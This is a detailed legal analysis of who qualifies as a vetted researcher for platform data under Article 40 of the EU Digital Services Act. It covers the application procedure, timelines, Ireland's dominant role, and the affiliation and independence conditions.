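# Who counts as a vetted researcher: eligibility for platform data under EU and UK law, and lessons for access to frontier AI models

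## The legal right to platform data and how a researcher applies

In European Union law, a vetted researcher is a person whom a national regulator has approved to obtain internal data from a very large online platform for one specific research project. The status comes from Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation of online services. Researchers have been able to apply since late October 2025, when *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) came into force. The European Commission issued this regulation under a power in the DSA to set out the detailed procedure. Also in 2025, the United Kingdom gave its ministers the power to create a similar right, but they have not yet used that power. Outside testing of the most advanced AI models now also raises the questions of who may examine a powerful company's systems and who decides.

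### Why the right exists

Before the new legal right, outsiders who wanted to study a large platform's internal data needed the company's consent. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), access rested on voluntary initiatives, which left third parties little room to study how a platform's choices affected everyone else. Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes an early "Wild West" period when academics copied pages with automated software or made private deals with companies. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users, which an academic had collected through a personality quiz app. Facebook responded by blocking outside software from much of the data it had been able to retrieve.

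More closures followed. Many researchers relied on an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts on its services, the year after. X continued to sell access at high fees. TikTok offered a research API, but Goanta and Iamnitchi describe it as incomplete and buggy. When Twitter withdrew its free API, no law required it to keep one, and researchers in the middle of long studies had nobody to appeal to.

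Platforms did not welcome a legal duty in place of these voluntary arrangements. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, who recalled the companies' argument that the data were highly sensitive and researchers would handle them negligently. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell such data. The worry about careless researchers had some basis, though, since the Cambridge Analytica data had passed through an academic's hands. The DSA addresses both sides' concerns by having a public authority, rather than the company, decide on access to internal data and by requiring every applicant to qualify.

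In the delegated regulation, the European Commission also describes researchers' findings as valuable input for enforcing the DSA and a way to hold the largest platforms accountable. The DSA requires these platforms to assess each year what harm their services may do and to take steps against it, but they have an obvious incentive to judge themselves leniently.

### The platforms, the risks and the authorities

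The right covers only the largest services. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, as very large online platforms (VLOPs) or very large online search engines (VLOSEs). Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that nearly half the companies concerned are not American. They include the Chinese owners of TikTok, Temu, Shein and AliExpress, and European firms such as Booking.com and Zalando. The Commission's list of 24 July 2026 had 25 services, ranging from YouTube, with 416.6 million users, to the pornography site XNXX, with exactly 45 million.

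The companies mostly report these user numbers themselves. When Stripchat, another pornography site, fell below the threshold, the Commission ended its designation in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later. A researcher can therefore lose the right to a platform's data if the platform loses enough users.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list, bringing the total to 28, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). All three have until the end of December 2026 to comply with the duties of very large platforms, including the duty to give vetted researchers access to data. The Commission listed ChatGPT as a search engine because it searches the web to answer users. Weller called this odd and attributed it to the DSA's lack of a separate category for very large AI services.

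Research under Article 40 has to concern a systemic risk, meaning one of the kinds of harm in Article 34(1) of the DSA. These are:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

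The Commission supervises how very large platforms carry out their special duties. The Digital Services Coordinators, the independent authorities that each member state has appointed to enforce the DSA, vet researchers. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its main EU establishment makes the final decision on each application.

### Two routes: public and non-public data

Article 40 gives researchers two separate rights. Article 40(12) lets a researcher request public data, meaning what anyone can already see on the platform's interface. *KOA Leitfaden Art 40 DSA*, a guide from the Austrian regulator KommAustria, gives as examples visible posts, counts of reactions, shares and comments, and aggregate reach figures. The right is useful because researchers can get this material in bulk and in a usable form. The researcher applies directly to the platform, which must respond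 without undue delay and, where technically possible, supply the data in real time. Researchers at non-profit bodies can use this route without belonging to a research organisation.

No coordinator can file such a request for a researcher. A researcher whom a platform rejects can complain to a coordinator or to the Commission, but the Commission looks for patterns of infringement and does not rule on single cases. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines what that decision means for researchers.

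Under Article 40(4), only vetted researchers can obtain non-public data, which a platform holds but does not display. The delegated regulation lists many examples, including the history of what individual users saw and how they reacted, the data used to personalise recommendations, advertising prices such as cost per click, records of moderation decisions, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different groups of users and compares what they do. The list is open-ended, and in principle a researcher may request any type of data.

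Applicants have to describe data they have never seen, so each platform must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, with suggested conditions for sharing them. The catalogues are not binding, so a researcher may request data that a catalogue omits, and a coordinator may set different conditions. Weller judged in September 2026 that the catalogues were still underdeveloped and highly superficial.

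Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough. If the data are also available from another source, the application has to explain why that source is unsuitable, for example because its data are unreliable or in the wrong format. Research projects often need both public and non-public data. Goanta and Iamnitchi, with a third colleague, wanted to study how paid influencers and live-streaming may have boosted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that were public in principle but that TikTok's API failed to deliver reliably, and for reports by users and internal moderation guidelines, which outsiders cannot see.

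### Seven conditions, one project

To become a vetted researcher, an applicant has to demonstrate all seven of the conditions in Article 40(8). Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers to common questions, has them in this order:

1. Affiliation with a research organisation, as the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive defines the term.
2. Independence from commercial interests.
3. Disclosure of the funding behind the research.
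4. Ability to meet the security, confidentiality and data protection requirements that the requested data call for.
5. Necessity and proportionality of the data, and of the period of access, to the purpose of the research.
6. A purpose within the study of systemic risks in the EU and of platforms' measures against them.
7. A commitment to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time after the research ends.

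Applicants for public data must meet conditions 2 to 5 and use the data solely for research on systemic risks. They do not need the affiliation or the promise to publish.

Nearly all of these conditions apply to the study rather than the researcher. Whether data are necessary depends on the study's research question, and adequate security depends on which data it uses. Even the declaration of independence, as worded in the delegated regulation, concerns commercial interests relevant to the specific project. Only the affiliation would carry over unchanged from one study to the next. Vetted status is therefore tied to a project. Article 2(1) of the delegated regulation defines the application as one for vetted status "for a specific research project". Similarly, under section 187 of Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), the regulator designates a person as a vetted researcher for the research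 in the application.

Coimisiún na Meán spells out what this means in practice:

- A team that already holds a dataset and wants to put it to a second project must apply again.
- A colleague who joins after the coordinator has sent its demand to the platform needs a new application too, and there is no procedure for changing the list of names while an application is pending.
- A team that needs the data for longer than the period it was granted must also start again.
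- The portal accepts only one platform per application, although applications within the same project can share much of their text.

A researcher may submit any number of applications and belong to several teams at once, but each application must separately meet all seven conditions.

The need for separate applications burdens comparative research most. A study of election content on TikTok, Snapchat and Amazon's store would need three applications, and authorities in Ireland, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, respectively, would make the final decisions. The authorities don't have to reach the same decision, although the Commission encourages coordinators to agree on common working criteria.

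There is still a decent argument for this design. The data may include what named individuals watched, and nobody can judge whether handing them over is proportionate without knowing what they are for. But the design makes results harder to check, because vetted researchers may not show the data to peer reviewers or to colleagues outside the application. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect this to cause trouble for peer review and reproducibility, and think highly sensitive studies may need new forms of both. Another team that doubts a finding would have to apply for the same data and wait for a decision.

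### From application to access

The principal researcher applies for the team's vetted status and for the data in a single application, filed on the DSA data access portal, which the Commission hosts. The application must include each team member's proof of affiliation, declaration of independence and commitment to publish. It must also describe the project's funding, the data requested and their format, why the team needs the data and for how long, the planned research, the risks to confidentiality and personal data, and the measures against those risks. It also needs a short summary, which the coordinator will publish if the application succeeds.

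Goanta and Iamnitchi prepared their application to the standard of a research grant, which was not enough. An application under Article 40 opens an administrative procedure that someone can later challenge in court, and they came to see it as "an institutional application with a researcher's face". They advise bringing in the university's data protection officer, information security staff, data managers and lawyers from the start. Teams that span several universities have more to settle, including contracts on who is liable if data leak.

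The researcher can then apply either to the coordinator of the country where their research organisation is based or directly to the coordinator of establishment, the one in the country where the platform has its main EU establishment. Researchers outside the EU can also apply, and the coordinator of establishment is the natural choice for them. A home coordinator makes an initial assessment and forwards it with the file, but this assessment is not binding. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied through the Dutch coordinator and assumed that Dutch administrative law would govern the case, but the decision came from Dublin, under Irish law.

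The coordinator of establishment has 80 working days from submission to decide. Any time a home coordinator spends on its assessment counts towards the 80 days, because the delegated regulation defines an application as one submitted to either authority. The coordinator of establishment may consult data protection authorities and independent experts who have no ties to the platform or the applicants. In justified cases it can take longer, provided it gives the principal researcher its reasons and a new date. The delegated regulation sets no maximum length for the extension.

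Applicants who are refused receive the reasons and may apply again. The coordinator must publish an overview of every successful request on the portal, but refusals do not appear there. Later applicants therefore learn about refusals only when someone chooses to describe one, as Goanta and Iamnitchi did.

If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal demand for the data, called a reasoned request. The request sets the start and end dates of access and the access modalities, which are the technical, legal and organisational conditions under which the researchers will work. They may receive files over a secure connection or have to analyse the data inside a controlled system from which they can take nothing.

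The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, which Article 40(5) allows on only two grounds. It can argue that it does not have access to the data, or that handing them over would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, trade secrets in particular. Under Article 40(6) it must also propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. Commercial objections can at most justify stricter security around the data, not an automatic refusal.

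Neither ground for an amendment request concerns the researcher. A platform that believes the applicant is secretly working for a competitor cannot raise that in its request, because eligibility is legally a matter between the applicant and the coordinator.

The coordinator then has 15 days to decide on the amendment request. If the platform claims that giving access would create a vulnerability, the coordinator considers whether the platform has substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the access modalities already reduce the risk.

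A platform that still disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator can decline. If it accepts, the two sides have 20 working days to choose a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last at most 40 working days. The coordinator must tell the principal researcher about these steps and may invite them to take part, although the dispute is formally between the platform and the coordinator. If mediation fails, the coordinator's last decision stands. Both sides keep their right to go to court before, during and after mediation.

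Once the researchers have the data, the platform must also supply the codebooks and other documentation needed to understand the data. The platform may not restrict the researchers' use of standard analytical tools, or impose rules on storage and deletion, unless the reasoned request provides for such limits.

Under Article 40(10), the coordinator must end a researcher's access if an investigation shows that the researcher no longer meets the conditions, but it must first let the researcher respond. Information from a third party can prompt the investigation. A platform could presumably be that third party, which would give it a late and indirect way to raise the doubts about eligibility that it could not raise in an amendment request.

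### How long it takes

The DSA sets deadlines in days, which include weekends under general EU rules, while the delegated regulation sets them in working days. The timetable below assumes that every party takes the full time allowed.

| Step | Who acts | Limit | Weeks since application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | Coordinator of establishment | 80 working days | 16 |
| Amendment request | Platform | 15 days | 18 |
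| Decision on the amendment request | Coordinator of establishment | 15 days | 20 |
| Request for mediation | Platform | 5 working days | 21 |
| Choice of mediator and start | Platform and coordinator | 20 working days | 25 |
| Mediation | Platform and coordinator | up to 40 working days | 33 |

The working days add up to 145, or 29 weeks, and the two 15-day periods add a little over four more. The total is about 33 weeks, or seven and a half months, not counting public holidays, extensions and any court case. If the platform accepts the request at once, the process takes 16 weeks plus whatever time the request allows for delivery. If the platform objects but the coordinator declines to mediate, it takes about 21 weeks.

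So far, the process has been slower than these time limits suggest. The portal opened on 28 October 2025, and Goanta and Iamnitchi applied that day. They were refused on 19 February 2026, close to the limit of 80 working days. An application made the same day that passed through every stage in the table, with no extension, would have been finished by the second half of June. Yet in mid-September, 46 weeks after the opening, Weller told the Hamburg conference that no coordinator had approved a single application for non-public data. This is one lecturer's claim, recorded in another scholar's notes, but it is consistent with other reports. The law firm Matheson also knew of no reasoned request from Ireland when it wrote *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, after the Irish guidance of February 2026. According to PPC Land, applicants withdrew six of the eight applications that the German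 coordinator had received by the end of 2025.

If that is right, platforms' objections cannot explain the wait, because a platform can object only once a reasoned request exists. The time has been spent on the stage in the first row of the table. Weller described coordinators who examine applications very closely and ask several rounds of questions before they consider approval. The authorities are short of staff, and the first applicants had little guidance because much of it came out only after they had filed. Some of this should improve with practice. Goanta and Iamnitchi, who failed on five of the seven conditions, count applying too early among their mistakes.

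### Why Ireland decides most cases

The coordinator of establishment decides on applications, and most of the companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025) listed 15 of the 25 designated services there. By July 2026, with WhatsApp on the list, Ireland had 16 of 25: five Google services, three Meta services, TikTok, X, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Bing, Apple's App Store, Shein and Temu. The Netherlands came next with four. ChatGPT has since joined the Irish group, and Roblox has joined the Dutch one. Reddit's group is unclear, because the Commission's press release assigned it to Ireland but its supervision page, updated the same day, assigned it to the Netherlands.

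For researchers who study social media, the deciding authority is therefore nearly always Coimisiún na Meán in Dublin. Because it expects many applications, it encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their home coordinator. This spreads the initial review, but final decisions still go through a single queue. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that a weak application wastes the applicants' time and also takes a place that another researcher needed.

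Section 187 of the *Broadcasting Act 2009*, which the Irish parliament inserted in 2024, fills in some of what the DSA leaves to the member states. Under it the regulator sets the form of the application, and an application forwarded by another country's coordinator counts as an application to the Irish one. At any point before it decides, the regulator can require the applicant to supply more information by a deadline it sets. A platform that receives a reasoned request must provide the data under Irish law as well as EU law. Under section 187 the regulator "may" designate an applicant who meets the conditions, whereas under Article 40(8) of the DSA a coordinator "shall" do so. An EU regulation takes precedence over national law, so the Irish wording should not allow the regulator to reject a qualified applicant.

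An application can still fail on procedural grounds. Coimisiún na Meán assesses documents only in English or Irish. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team worked full time at two Dutch universities, so affiliation should have been the easiest condition to prove, but they failed it because their supporting documents were in another language.

The route to court is less settled. Coimisiún na Meán notes that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation expressly gives a platform a right to appeal against a reasoned request, and section 187 contains no right of appeal for either side. Matheson, which advises companies on the procedure, points to the appeal routes elsewhere in the *Broadcasting Act 2009*. On its reading, a platform that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all may have to challenge the reasoned request when it arrives, within tight time limits. The platform might therefore have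 to start proceedings in about the sixteenth week, before the amendment request and mediation over the details of the data had finished.

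## Affiliation with a research organisation

Article 40(8)(a) of the DSA requires every vetted researcher to be affiliated to a research organisation, as defined in copyright law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), known as the Copyright Directive, allows research organisations to copy texts and images in bulk for computer analysis without asking the rightholders. Its drafters had to separate universities from companies, so Article 2(1) defines a research organisation by its purpose, its finances and who controls it. They wrote the definition with copyright in mind, and it does not cover data security or research skill.

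### The definition, part by part

A research organisation's primary goal must be scientific research, or education that also involves scientific research. Its legal form doesn't matter. Universities, their libraries, research institutes and hospitals that carry out research can all qualify. Research in the humanities counts as much as research in the natural sciences. The test is the main purpose of the whole entity, so a body that does research on the side does not qualify, even if the research is good. The EU's rules on state aid contain a similar definition, and Lexxion's *Research Organisations, their Primary Objectives and their Shareholders* reports that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treated the primary goal as the key criterion in that definition.

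The body must also work on a not-for-profit basis, put all its profits back into its research, or act under a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. According to recital 12 of the directive, public funding, a provision of national law or a public contract can each be a sign of such recognition. A private university that pays dividends to its owners fails the first two tests, so it needs a recognised mission.

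Under the last part of the definition, a company with decisive influence over the body, for example as a shareholder or member, must not be able to get preferential access to the results. On the wording of Article 2(1), a body can still meet this condition if the company has influence but no preferential access. However, recital 12 excludes bodies where a company's control "could result in" such access, so the body would need some arrangement to rule it out. The clause does not stop companies from paying for research. Recital 11 mentions the EU's policy of encouraging universities to work with the private sector, and it lets them use a private partner's tools for text mining. That permission does not extend to platform data, because each of the partner's staff would have to qualify before seeing any.

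The Hamburg Regional Court read the German version of these rules generously when a photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for training AI models, because one of his pictures was in a dataset. *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters* (Quintais, 2025) explains that the court accepted LAION as a research organisation even though companies trained commercial models on the dataset and some of LAION's members did paid work for such companies. The ruling does not bind Digital Services Coordinators, but if they reason the same way, an institute with industry ties will pass the affiliation test, and those ties will matter only under the separate condition of independence from commercial interests.

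Quintais also points to a weakness in borrowing the definition from a directive. Member states implement directives through national laws, so each may have worded the definition slightly differently, whereas the DSA applies directly and should mean the same everywhere. Quintais argues for a single EU-wide meaning, which the Court of Justice may have to supply. Until it does, a home coordinator could in principle accept a body that the Dublin coordinator then rejects.

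EU law also does not settle what counts as scientific research. Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more* traces the phrase back to at least a 1992 directive and finds no clear attempt to define it anywhere. The European Commission proposed a definition on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that Tampere University discusses in its comments on new data protection guidelines. Members of the European Parliament have tabled a wide range of amendments. The definition is meant for data protection law, so even if it passes, it may guide coordinators without binding them. For now, coordinators have to judge for themselves whether, for example, a campaign group's audit of a recommendation algorithm is scientific research.

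### Civil society organisations and recital 97

That judgement matters most for non-governmental organisations (NGOs), many of which study platforms, though few exist mainly to do research. Under Recital 97 of the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022), the term "research organisation" may also cover civil society groups whose scientific research has "the primary goal of supporting their public interest mission".

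Recital 97 of the Digital Services Act fits awkwardly with Article 2(1) of the Copyright Directive. Article 2(1) requires research to be the body's primary goal, while recital 97 allows research whose main purpose is to support the body's mission. A digital rights group that exists to campaign and employs three data analysts would fail under Article 2(1) alone, but could pass under recital 97 if the analysts' work is scientific.

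Recital 97 seems better read as extending eligibility to some civil society organisations that do not meet the directive's definition of a research organisation. If it only confirmed that NGOs devoted to research qualify, it would be almost redundant, since those NGOs already meet the definition, and the words "for the purpose of this Regulation" would be pointless. A cautious coordinator could still adopt that narrower reading, because a recital helps to interpret the articles of an EU law but cannot contradict them, and Article 40(8)(a) refers to the directive's definition without mentioning civil society.

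The Center for User Rights, a project of the German civil rights organisation GFF, takes the broader view. Under its guidance, civil society organisations count as research institutions if they do scientific research in support of a public-interest mission and pass the financial or public-mission test. In one of its worked examples, a German organisation requests data on how an Irish-based platform shows users election content from influencers. The German coordinator checks the application and sends it to Ireland, as it would for a university. Coimisiún na Meán repeats recital 97's wording, including "may include", in its answers to applicants and does not say which reading it will adopt. No approvals for non-public data had been reported by mid-September 2026, so NGOs had no known successful application to use as a model.

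### What counts as proof

Applicants have to show both their own affiliation and the scientific nature of their institution, as RWTH Aachen, a German technical university, advises researchers. The scientific nature of a well-known university is obvious, but a small NGO or a new institute will probably need to provide its statutes, accounts and examples of published research. The delegated regulation does not set up a register of approved organisations, so a borderline body cannot settle its status in advance. However, KommAustria, the Austrian coordinator, invites researchers to get in touch before they apply.

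Article 8 of the European Commission's delegated regulation requires "a confirmation of affiliation" for each applicant. Recital 11 suggests documentary evidence of an employment contract "or any other form of legal association with the research organisation". The regulation does not define legal association, but enrolment, a scholarship agreement, a visiting appointment and an honorary fellowship could all plausibly qualify.

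The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024), published for comment that October, had a stricter rule. Article 8 of the draft required both a confirmation of affiliation and "documentary evidence of the existence of a formal relationship". The final text requires only the confirmation and moves the documents into a recital as an example. Under that wording, a signed letter from the university could be enough.

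The final version also dropped two rules from the draft that would have helped applicants. One gave the coordinator that received an application five working days to confirm that it was complete or say what was missing, after which the researcher could correct and resubmit it. The other required coordinators to publish the languages they accept. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team waited almost 80 working days to learn that it had failed the affiliation condition because its supporting documents were in the wrong language. Under the draft's rules, they would probably have known within a week or two. The Commission extended the decision deadline from 21 to 80 working days, which gives overloaded coordinators more time, but it could have kept the early check as well.

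According to the memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), the Commission received 133 contributions to a call for evidence in 2023 and 109 on the draft, the latter mainly from researchers, coordinators and businesses. These contributions could not have led the Commission to remove the affiliation condition in the delegated regulation, because Article 40(13) of the DSA lets it set technical conditions and procedures, and a delegated regulation cannot rewrite the definition that the DSA adopts.

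Respondents could ask for clarity and for changes at the edges:

- Many wanted a public record of successful requests, as Vermeulen (2024), in *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40*, notes. They got it, in the form of the overviews on the data access portal.
- Dregelies et al., in *Opinion on the delegated act on Art. 40 DSA*, proposed a new article that would have given peer reviewers access to a project's data on request, with their names kept off the portal. The Commission did not adopt it, so a reviewer with an impeccable university post still cannot see the data.
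- CELE, an Argentine centre for the study of free expression, commented on the draft together with the Brazilian group InternetLab. CELE's *Data Access for Researchers*, written after the final text appeared, still complains that it has no clear parameters for vetting and leaves coordinators wide discretion.

Vermeulen had made much the same point about the draft, which left most of the interpretation to the coordinators. The final text encourages them to agree on common criteria but does not supply any.

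### Nine test cases

The table applies these rules to nine kinds of applicant. The answers are predictions based on the rules' wording and cover affiliation only. Some applicants who pass here will fail on independence or data security.

| Applicant | Likely answer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | Yes | Article 2(1) of the Copyright Directive covers universities; an employment contract proves the link |
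| Doctoral student without an employment contract | Yes | "Any other form of legal association", recital 11 of the delegated regulation |
| NGO with a research unit | Perhaps | Recital 97 of the DSA |
| Investigative journalist | No, unless a research organisation also takes them on | Primary goal, Article 2(1) |
| Freelance data scientist | No, if working alone | Affiliation, Article 40(8)(a) of the DSA |
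| Employee of a university spin-off | Usually no | Primary goal and the profit test, Article 2(1) |
| Employee of a corporate laboratory | No | Primary goal, profit and preferential access, Article 2(1) |
| Researcher at a US university | Yes | No territorial limit in Article 40(8); non-profit status, Article 2(1)(a) |
| Team with one ineligible member | Not as filed | Article 8(a) of the delegated regulation covers each applicant |

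Doctoral students and others on short contracts have more trouble keeping vetted status than getting it, because researchers who lose their affiliation also lose access. Van de Kerkhof (2025) warns in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* that the process is so slow that researchers on fixed-term funding may receive data only after the money has run out. A student who graduates before the data arrives would need a new link to a research organisation, such as a visiting post.

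An NGO's research unit can meet Article 2(1) directly if the NGO sets it up as a separate, non-profit legal entity whose main purpose is research. Its staff then do not need to rely on recital 97. If the unit is only a department, the coordinator will assess the NGO as a whole.

A newspaper's primary goal is journalism, and most newspapers are also businesses. A non-profit newsroom comes closer to qualifying because it has a public-interest mission and may run careful statistical studies. It could reasonably apply under recital 97, but it would have to persuade the coordinator that its investigations are scientific research. A fellowship or joint appointment at a university is a more reliable route, though a journalist who also works for a commercial publisher would still have to show independence from that publisher's interests.

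Coimisiún na Meán tells NGO staff, journalists, independent researchers and corporate researchers that anyone can apply, but only people affiliated with a research organisation can succeed. Article 2(3) of the delegated regulation may mislead freelancers because it defines an applicant as a person who applies "either individually, in a group or as part of an entity". Applying individually means applying without colleagues, and the applicant must still be affiliated. It is less clear whether a university can make a freelancer eligible by hiring them. A part-time research post should be enough. A contract to supply services for a few weeks is arguably a legal association too, but a coordinator could reasonably reply that a supplier is not affiliated with its customer.

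A spin-off might qualify if it were founded mainly to do research and reinvested all its profits. Venture investors seldom accept that, and even if they did, an investor that controlled the company and had early access to its results would disqualify it. Academics who hold a stake in a spin-off usually keep their university post and can apply through the university, but the stake then makes it harder to meet the independence condition.

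A corporate laboratory does not qualify as a research organisation, even if it publishes everything, because it is not a separate entity from the company, and the company exists to make money. A non-profit institute endowed by a technology firm can qualify if the firm only donates, but not if the firm controls it, for instance by appointing the board, and could see findings before others do.

Applicants do not have to be based in the EU. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on the digital society, concludes that Article 40's only geographical restriction is that the research must concern risks in the EU. Vermeulen quotes the legal scholar Martin Husovec making the same point. The definition does favour European organisations in one respect, because a public-interest mission counts only if a member state recognises it. A state university in Ohio or São Paulo therefore has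 to qualify by being non-profit or by reinvesting its profits, which most will manage easily. Rules on sending personal data outside the EU may then restrict what data they receive or how they receive it.

Van de Kerkhof finds this openness risky. Some universities are under political pressure, and he mentions Russia and, more recently, Florida. A government could press such a university to hand over data about Europeans. The affiliation test does not exclude these universities, since they are still non-profit. The delegated regulation mentions risks to the security of the Union only as a reason for a coordinator to take longer to decide, and van de Kerkhof doubts that coordinators have sufficient means to refuse. They could perhaps refuse under the data security condition, by finding that the applicant cannot keep the data confidential.

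Mixed teams are common in this field. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), an overview of the barriers that researchers still face under Article 40, has authors at institutions in Austria, Ireland and the United States. Such a team can apply together, because there is no limit on numbers and each member can have a different affiliation. Adding a freelance engineer or a journalist could lead to the whole application being refused, because the coordinator has to verify the affiliation of every person named in it and the team cannot change the names while it is pending. A coordinator might agree to vet the others and disregard the ineligible member, but neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation provides for that, and after a refusal the team would have to start the 80 working days again. It is safer to leave the person out. They can still help to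 design the study and write about its published results, but they may not see the data.

### Should the test be institutional at all?

The main argument for requiring an institutional affiliation is that somebody must answer for the data. Under Article 40, the coordinator's only sanction against a researcher is to end access, which achieves little once the researcher has copied the files. A university can discipline or dismiss the person responsible. It usually has a data protection officer, an ethics committee and enough money to pay damages. It will also still exist if someone discovers a leak ten years later.

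An institutional test is also quick to apply. A coordinator can check a letter from a university in minutes, whereas short-staffed authorities don't have time to judge an unknown person's skill and honesty. The test also partly substitutes for a competence test. Article 37 of the DSA requires the firms that audit platforms every year to have proven expertise and adhere to professional ethics. Article 40(8) has no equivalent for researchers, apart from the ability to keep data safe, so an applicant's institution is the main evidence that they know how to do research.

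But the law secures this accountability only in part. The applicant is always a natural person, and the research organisation does not have to sign the application. In its 2024 draft, the Commission suggested a commitment letter from each applicant's organisation, covering both independence and the means to protect the data. In the final text, the letter is one possible way to prove security measures, and a declaration can establish independence. Van de Kerkhof lists researchers' liability among the questions the Commission left unresolved. If accountability is the reason for the test, the organisation should have to accept responsibility in writing.

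The affiliation test excludes people who have found out a good deal about platforms. Journalists broke the Cambridge Analytica story. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica showed that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race from seeing housing advertisements, and in 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published Facebook's internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. None of these reporters would have passed the test, but they didn't need vetted access because they relied on leaks, whistleblowers and their own experiments. They might also have found it unworkable to promise a regulator that they would use the data for only one approved project. The exclusion probably hurts independent technical researchers more, since many of them do slow, systematic work that resembles academic research and lack only the employer. The DSA gives people at non-profit bodies a looser rule for public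 data, but exposure histories and experiment results are not public.

The criticism that the test favours rich universities applies more to its security condition than to its affiliation condition. CELE argues that most institutions in the global south cannot afford the required technical safeguards and may have to depend on wealthier partners, which could limit their freedom to choose research topics. Proving affiliation costs a poor university no more than a rich one, and universities would still have to pay for the safeguards if the EU dropped the affiliation rule. Still, the two conditions reinforce each other for anyone outside a university. An independent researcher has to find an institution that will provide both affiliation and infrastructure, and that institution then decides which outsiders' research questions are worth supporting.

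Affiliation is also weak protection against the abuse that made platforms wary of sharing data. Aleksandr Kogan, who gathered the Facebook data for Cambridge Analytica, was a psychologist at the University of Cambridge and would have passed this test. He collected the data through his own company, so under Article 40 the condition of independence from commercial interests should have stopped him.

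## Independence from commercial interests and disclosure of funding

Kogan would plainly fail the requirement in Article 40(8)(b) of the DSA that vetted researchers be "independent from commercial interests", because his company had a customer for the data. Most applicants whose independence is open to question have weaker commercial ties, such as an old grant from a platform, some consulting work or a few shares.

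"Independent" can mean having no financial stake in the result, disclosing who funds the research, or being free from anyone else's control over it. A researcher may meet some of these standards but not others. For example, a researcher with a Google grant may declare it in every paper and publish whatever they find, while one who takes no money may still have to let a platform choose which data they see.

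Article 40(8)(b) of the DSA addresses researchers' commercial interests, and Article 40(8)(c) requires the application to disclose the funding of the research. None of the seven conditions addresses control over the research. The commitment to publish makes it harder for a funder to suppress a result, but otherwise the DSA relies on its procedure to limit the platform's influence. The coordinator chooses the researchers, and the platform may not add conditions. When the coordinator sets the access modalities, it must consider any proposed contract between the researcher and the platform, including non-disclosure agreements. This may leave a gap, because a broad agreement could go beyond protecting trade secrets and let the platform delay or block a paper.

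### What applicants have to declare

The European Commission's delegated regulation requires each applicant to declare their independence, but only from commercial interests "relevant to the specific project". It does not define "commercial interest". Recital 11 gives the declaration as one example of how to demonstrate independence, so a coordinator could accept other evidence or ask for more.

Under recital 12, applicants should name each funder and give the amount, nature and duration of its contribution. They should add the references of any EU-funded projects and, where available, the results of the funder's own evaluation. They should also state whether the funder has awarded the money or is still considering the bid, so a team can apply for data before it has won its grant. That helps a little because, as *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes,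 researchers often need data to win funding and need funding to get through the application for data.

This disclosure goes only to the coordinator. The coordinator's published overview covers the research topic, the platform, the data and the access modalities, but not the funders, so readers of the eventual paper have to rely on what the researchers choose to declare. The disclosure also covers only the project's funding. A researcher who has had Meta grants for ten years but runs the new study on university money has no Meta funding to disclose. Those grants affect eligibility only if they count as a commercial interest.

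Applicants asked Coimisiún na Meán whether earlier funding from a platform is a problem, and whether transparency is enough. It answered the second question: "Merely being transparent about commercial interests that exist would not suffice." It did not explain whether a finished grant counts as an existing interest.

Under both the Irish answer and the delegated regulation, disclosure can't replace independence, because the DSA has a separate condition for each. The regulation limits the declaration to interests relevant to the project. The Irish answer includes no such limit, although it refers applicants to the regulation. Suppose a statistician advises Zalando on clothing sizes and wants to study political videos on TikTok. She can sign the regulation's declaration, but she is not literally independent from commercial interests. A literal reading of the condition would exclude almost everyone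 who has ever worked with a company, so the regulation's limit is sensible. A strict coordinator could still object to it, because a delegated regulation cannot narrow a condition in the DSA itself.

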